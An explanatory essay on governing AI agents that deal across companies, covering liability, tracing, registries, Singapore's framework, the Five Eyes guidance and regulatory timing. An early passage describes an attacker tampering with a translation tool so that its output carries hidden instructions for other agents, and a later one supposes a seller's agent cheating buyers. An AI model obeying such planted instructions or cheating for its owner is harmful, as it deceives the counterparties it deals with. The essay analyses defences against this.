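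Mistakes are harder to undo when another company is involved. For example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller doesn't have to cancel the deal. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to notice the error, but it would also delay every sale made without one.

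In an open environment, an attacker might tamper with a popular translation tool so that its results contain hidden instructions, which agents at dozens of unconnected companies could then pass on. If tools are signed, an agent can check who published a tool before using it, and a registry can withdraw a harmful one. But stopping the spread might require several registries and marketplaces to halt at once. Nobody has the authority to order this, and Reid and colleagues point out that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

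A company can avoid some of this by keeping its agent tightly limited, as many firms already do with agents that serve customers.

### Making principals answerable

Dismissal deters people because they lose income and standing, but an agent loses neither, and its owner can start an identical copy within seconds. Dismissing the agent may not remove the fault either, since the copy has the same model and instructions. Holding the agent itself liable has a similar weakness, because it usually owns nothing that a court could take.

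Liability is a stronger deterrent when victims can more often trace an agent's actions to the person or company it acts for. Suppose a seller gains $1,000 by letting its agent cheat. If victims can trace one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than $10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they can trace eight in ten, a penalty just above $1,250 is enough.

A shell company that owns only $2,000 can't pay a larger fine, so it could still profit from cheating if it were rarely caught. A fine it could pay would deter it if it were caught often enough. Better tracing may therefore deter cheating more than higher fines would. Sellers with few assets might also need insurance or a deposit they would lose if they cheated.

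Reid and colleagues describe several ways to lose track of which principal an agent is acting for. Several people may share the account that the agent uses, one agent may serve many users without recording whose request it is following, or the company's records may not connect the agent to anyone. Companies can fix these problems internally with existing technology. But once agents deal with other companies, each company also has to keep signed records of what its agents did, in a form that investigators can combine with the other companies' records.

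Even complete records may not identify a culprit, because some harm results from many actions that were each reasonable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. But unlike a company, a group that worked together for a few minutes has no assets or directors.

Letting victims claim from the business they dealt with may be more practical. If Maya's translator hires a proofreading agent that leaks her guest guide, she could claim from the translator, which could then try to recover the money from the agent's owner. Maya wouldn't have to trace the whole chain, and the translator would have a reason to choose its partners carefully. Businesses would probably also be less willing to hire unknown agents, so open networks would grow more slowly.

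### Who should run registries and reputation scores?

Tracing agents requires a registry, and whoever runs it can become very powerful. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law could even ban transactions with unregistered agents. The registry's operator could then shut a business out of the market by deleting its entry.

The judgements in this table are rough, and a lot would depend on the rules each operator had to follow.

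| Operator | Concentration of power | Exclusion | Portability of records | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | High | Can keep out rivals | Poor, because records keep sellers loyal | Good, because it sees payments and can ban cheats |
| Public body | High, but courts can restrain it | May shut out foreigners or people without documents | Good within one country | Good at checking owners, slower to react to new tricks |
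| Industry group | Shared among members | May favour established firms | Good among members | Depends on whether members pay for enforcement |
| No one | Low at first | Low, because anyone can join | Good, because records are public | Poor |

A platform could probably start issuing identities to agents soonest, but Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial operator has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control, so people who run agents on their own computers would have no issuer. The researchers think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise a registry for open environments, though none has taken this on.

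Smaller groups are trying to run parts of the system. Agent Community's *The Multiplayer Agent Era* (2026) reports that the group applied on 12 August to run internet addresses ending in ".agent". Such a group may be more open to newcomers than a big platform, but it would need money to investigate complaints.

Some people would prefer no gatekeeper. The research funder Schmidt Sciences summarises an argument from ARIA, a British government research agency, that secure contracts made directly between agents can preserve pluralism. But someone would still have to settle disputes about the quality of work.

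The ERC-8004 registries also show how easily people can fill an open registry with coordinated reviews. Even without cheating, power may become concentrated, because agents with good reputations attract more customers and therefore more ratings. There may also be nobody to check what the registry contains. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that the share of Model Context Protocol tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

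Separating identity checks from ratings may be the most promising arrangement. A public body or industry group could confirm who owns each agent, and competing services could rate its work. A business that disagreed with one service's rating could still find customers through another.

Sellers would also need to be able to take their records to other marketplaces. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a marketplace could sign a statement about a seller, which the seller could show to buyers elsewhere. The marketplace should sign a statement of the seller's overall total, because if it signed one for each sale, a seller with 90 satisfied customers and 10 unhappy ones could show only the 90. A seller that had done badly in one marketplace could still hide its whole record there, unless the registry listed everywhere it had traded, which would reduce its privacy.

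### Public rules and programmes in 2026

Governments have so far mostly offered advice. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that use agents. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance and decide which actions need a person's approval. They should also test agents, restrict them to approved services and train the people who use them.

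Singapore's framework for governing AI agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added advice and case studies on systems with several agents and on agents from other companies. Companies can use the framework to help control their own agents, but because it is voluntary, the companies they deal with don't have to do the same.

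On 1 May, cyber security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on AI agents, which NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) summarises. The agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, as quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping some low-value processes instead of giving them to AI agents.

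Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies also want a person to approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Maya could probably still have an agent translate her guest guide, but this advice rules out letting one handle her guests' passport details.

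Britain is funding experiments with AI agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million to develop ways for agents to coordinate securely. Its main project is the Arena, a physical site where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, this is a deliberately created economy that is partly connected to the human one. ARIA now expects to open the Arena in early 2027, rather than in the third quarter of 2026 as first planned.

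The Arena could provide much better evidence than Moltbook, where nothing was at stake for the agents. Teams will compete for a prize pool of several million pounds, so they will have good reason to look for weaknesses in one another's agents. Still, a small economy at one site may not show what happens when millions of agents interact.

The Singaporean framework and the Five Eyes guidance are mainly for organisations, but individual users can follow much of their advice. Maya could let her agent search and compare prices freely, but approve each payment herself and keep her guests' records where the agent can't reach them. This would be less convenient, but a mistake by the agent would waste a little of her time rather than lose her savings.

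### Should governments wait?

Governments have reasonable grounds to wait before regulating. In mid-2026, few established firms were deliberately connecting their agents, so regulators would have to guess which problems will matter. Two decades ago, researchers wrote detailed standards for networks that never became popular. Early rules can also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and audits more easily than start-ups can.

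Some measures may become much harder to introduce if they are delayed. Reid and colleagues argue that basic infrastructure, emergency stops and network-wide monitoring are cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and may be impossible to add once many agents depend on those environments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* adds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

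How long to wait depends on how quickly those costs rise, and there is little evidence about that. Suppose a government has to choose between two identity systems. Adopting one now costs $10 million, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it is the wrong one and will cost $40 million to replace, so the expected cost is $30 million. If the government waits a year, it will know which system is better, but fraud will cost $15 million in the meantime. If the better system then costs $12 million, waiting is cheaper, at $27 million. If agents have spread so widely that it costs $25 million, waiting is more expensive, at $40 million.

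Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by starting with rules that are useful under any design and easy to change. One example is a duty to confidentially report serious failures to regulators. According to Reid and colleagues, existing databases mostly contain incidents that became public, while companies do not disclose less visible failures. These reports would help regulators decide which other rules they need. A duty to name a responsible owner for every agent that can spend money also seems worth introducing early. Detailed technical standards and a compulsory registry can probably wait.

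Governments can also delay risky uses of agents while they work out the rules, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. But voluntary advice is likely to fail where competition is strongest, because a company that follows it may lose customers to one that doesn't. A temporary ban on, say, agents that lend money to one another would put all the lenders it covered in the same position. The ban would need to cover foreign lenders too. An expiry date would force the government to review the evidence before extending it.
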